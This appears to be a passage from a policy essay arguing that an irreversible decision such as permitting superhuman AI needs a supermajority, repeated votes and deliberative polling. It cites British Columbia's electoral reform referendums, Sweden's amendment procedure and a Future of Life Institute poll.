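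A bare majority of those who take a side is too weak for an irreversible decision. In a survey, people who are unsure should count as not having agreed, because not objecting is different from consenting. Sixty percent would be a defensible threshold for a vote. British Columbia set that threshold in 2005 for a new voting system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. The proposal won 57.7% and failed, and when the province voted again four years later, support was only 39%. Under a simple majority rule, the province would have adopted a system that most voters then rejected. In a poll of 2,000 people with a margin of error of about 3 points, the equivalent of the 60% threshold would be at least 63%.

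British Columbia's second vote is also a reason to vote twice, with a general election in between, as Sweden requires for constitutional amendments. At least one deliberative poll should come before the first vote, so that voters know what people like them concluded after hearing both sides.

Supporters of development can object that these rules would let 41% of voters block a cure for cancer. That is a real drawback, and only an irreversible danger can justify it. A lower threshold would be enough for anything a later legislature could reverse.

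The threshold is attainable. Half of the respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll would allow superhuman AI once scientists confirmed it was safe, so reaching the threshold would also require the agreement of most of those who gave ambiguous answers. Developers who want the public's permission would therefore first have to satisfy the scientists.
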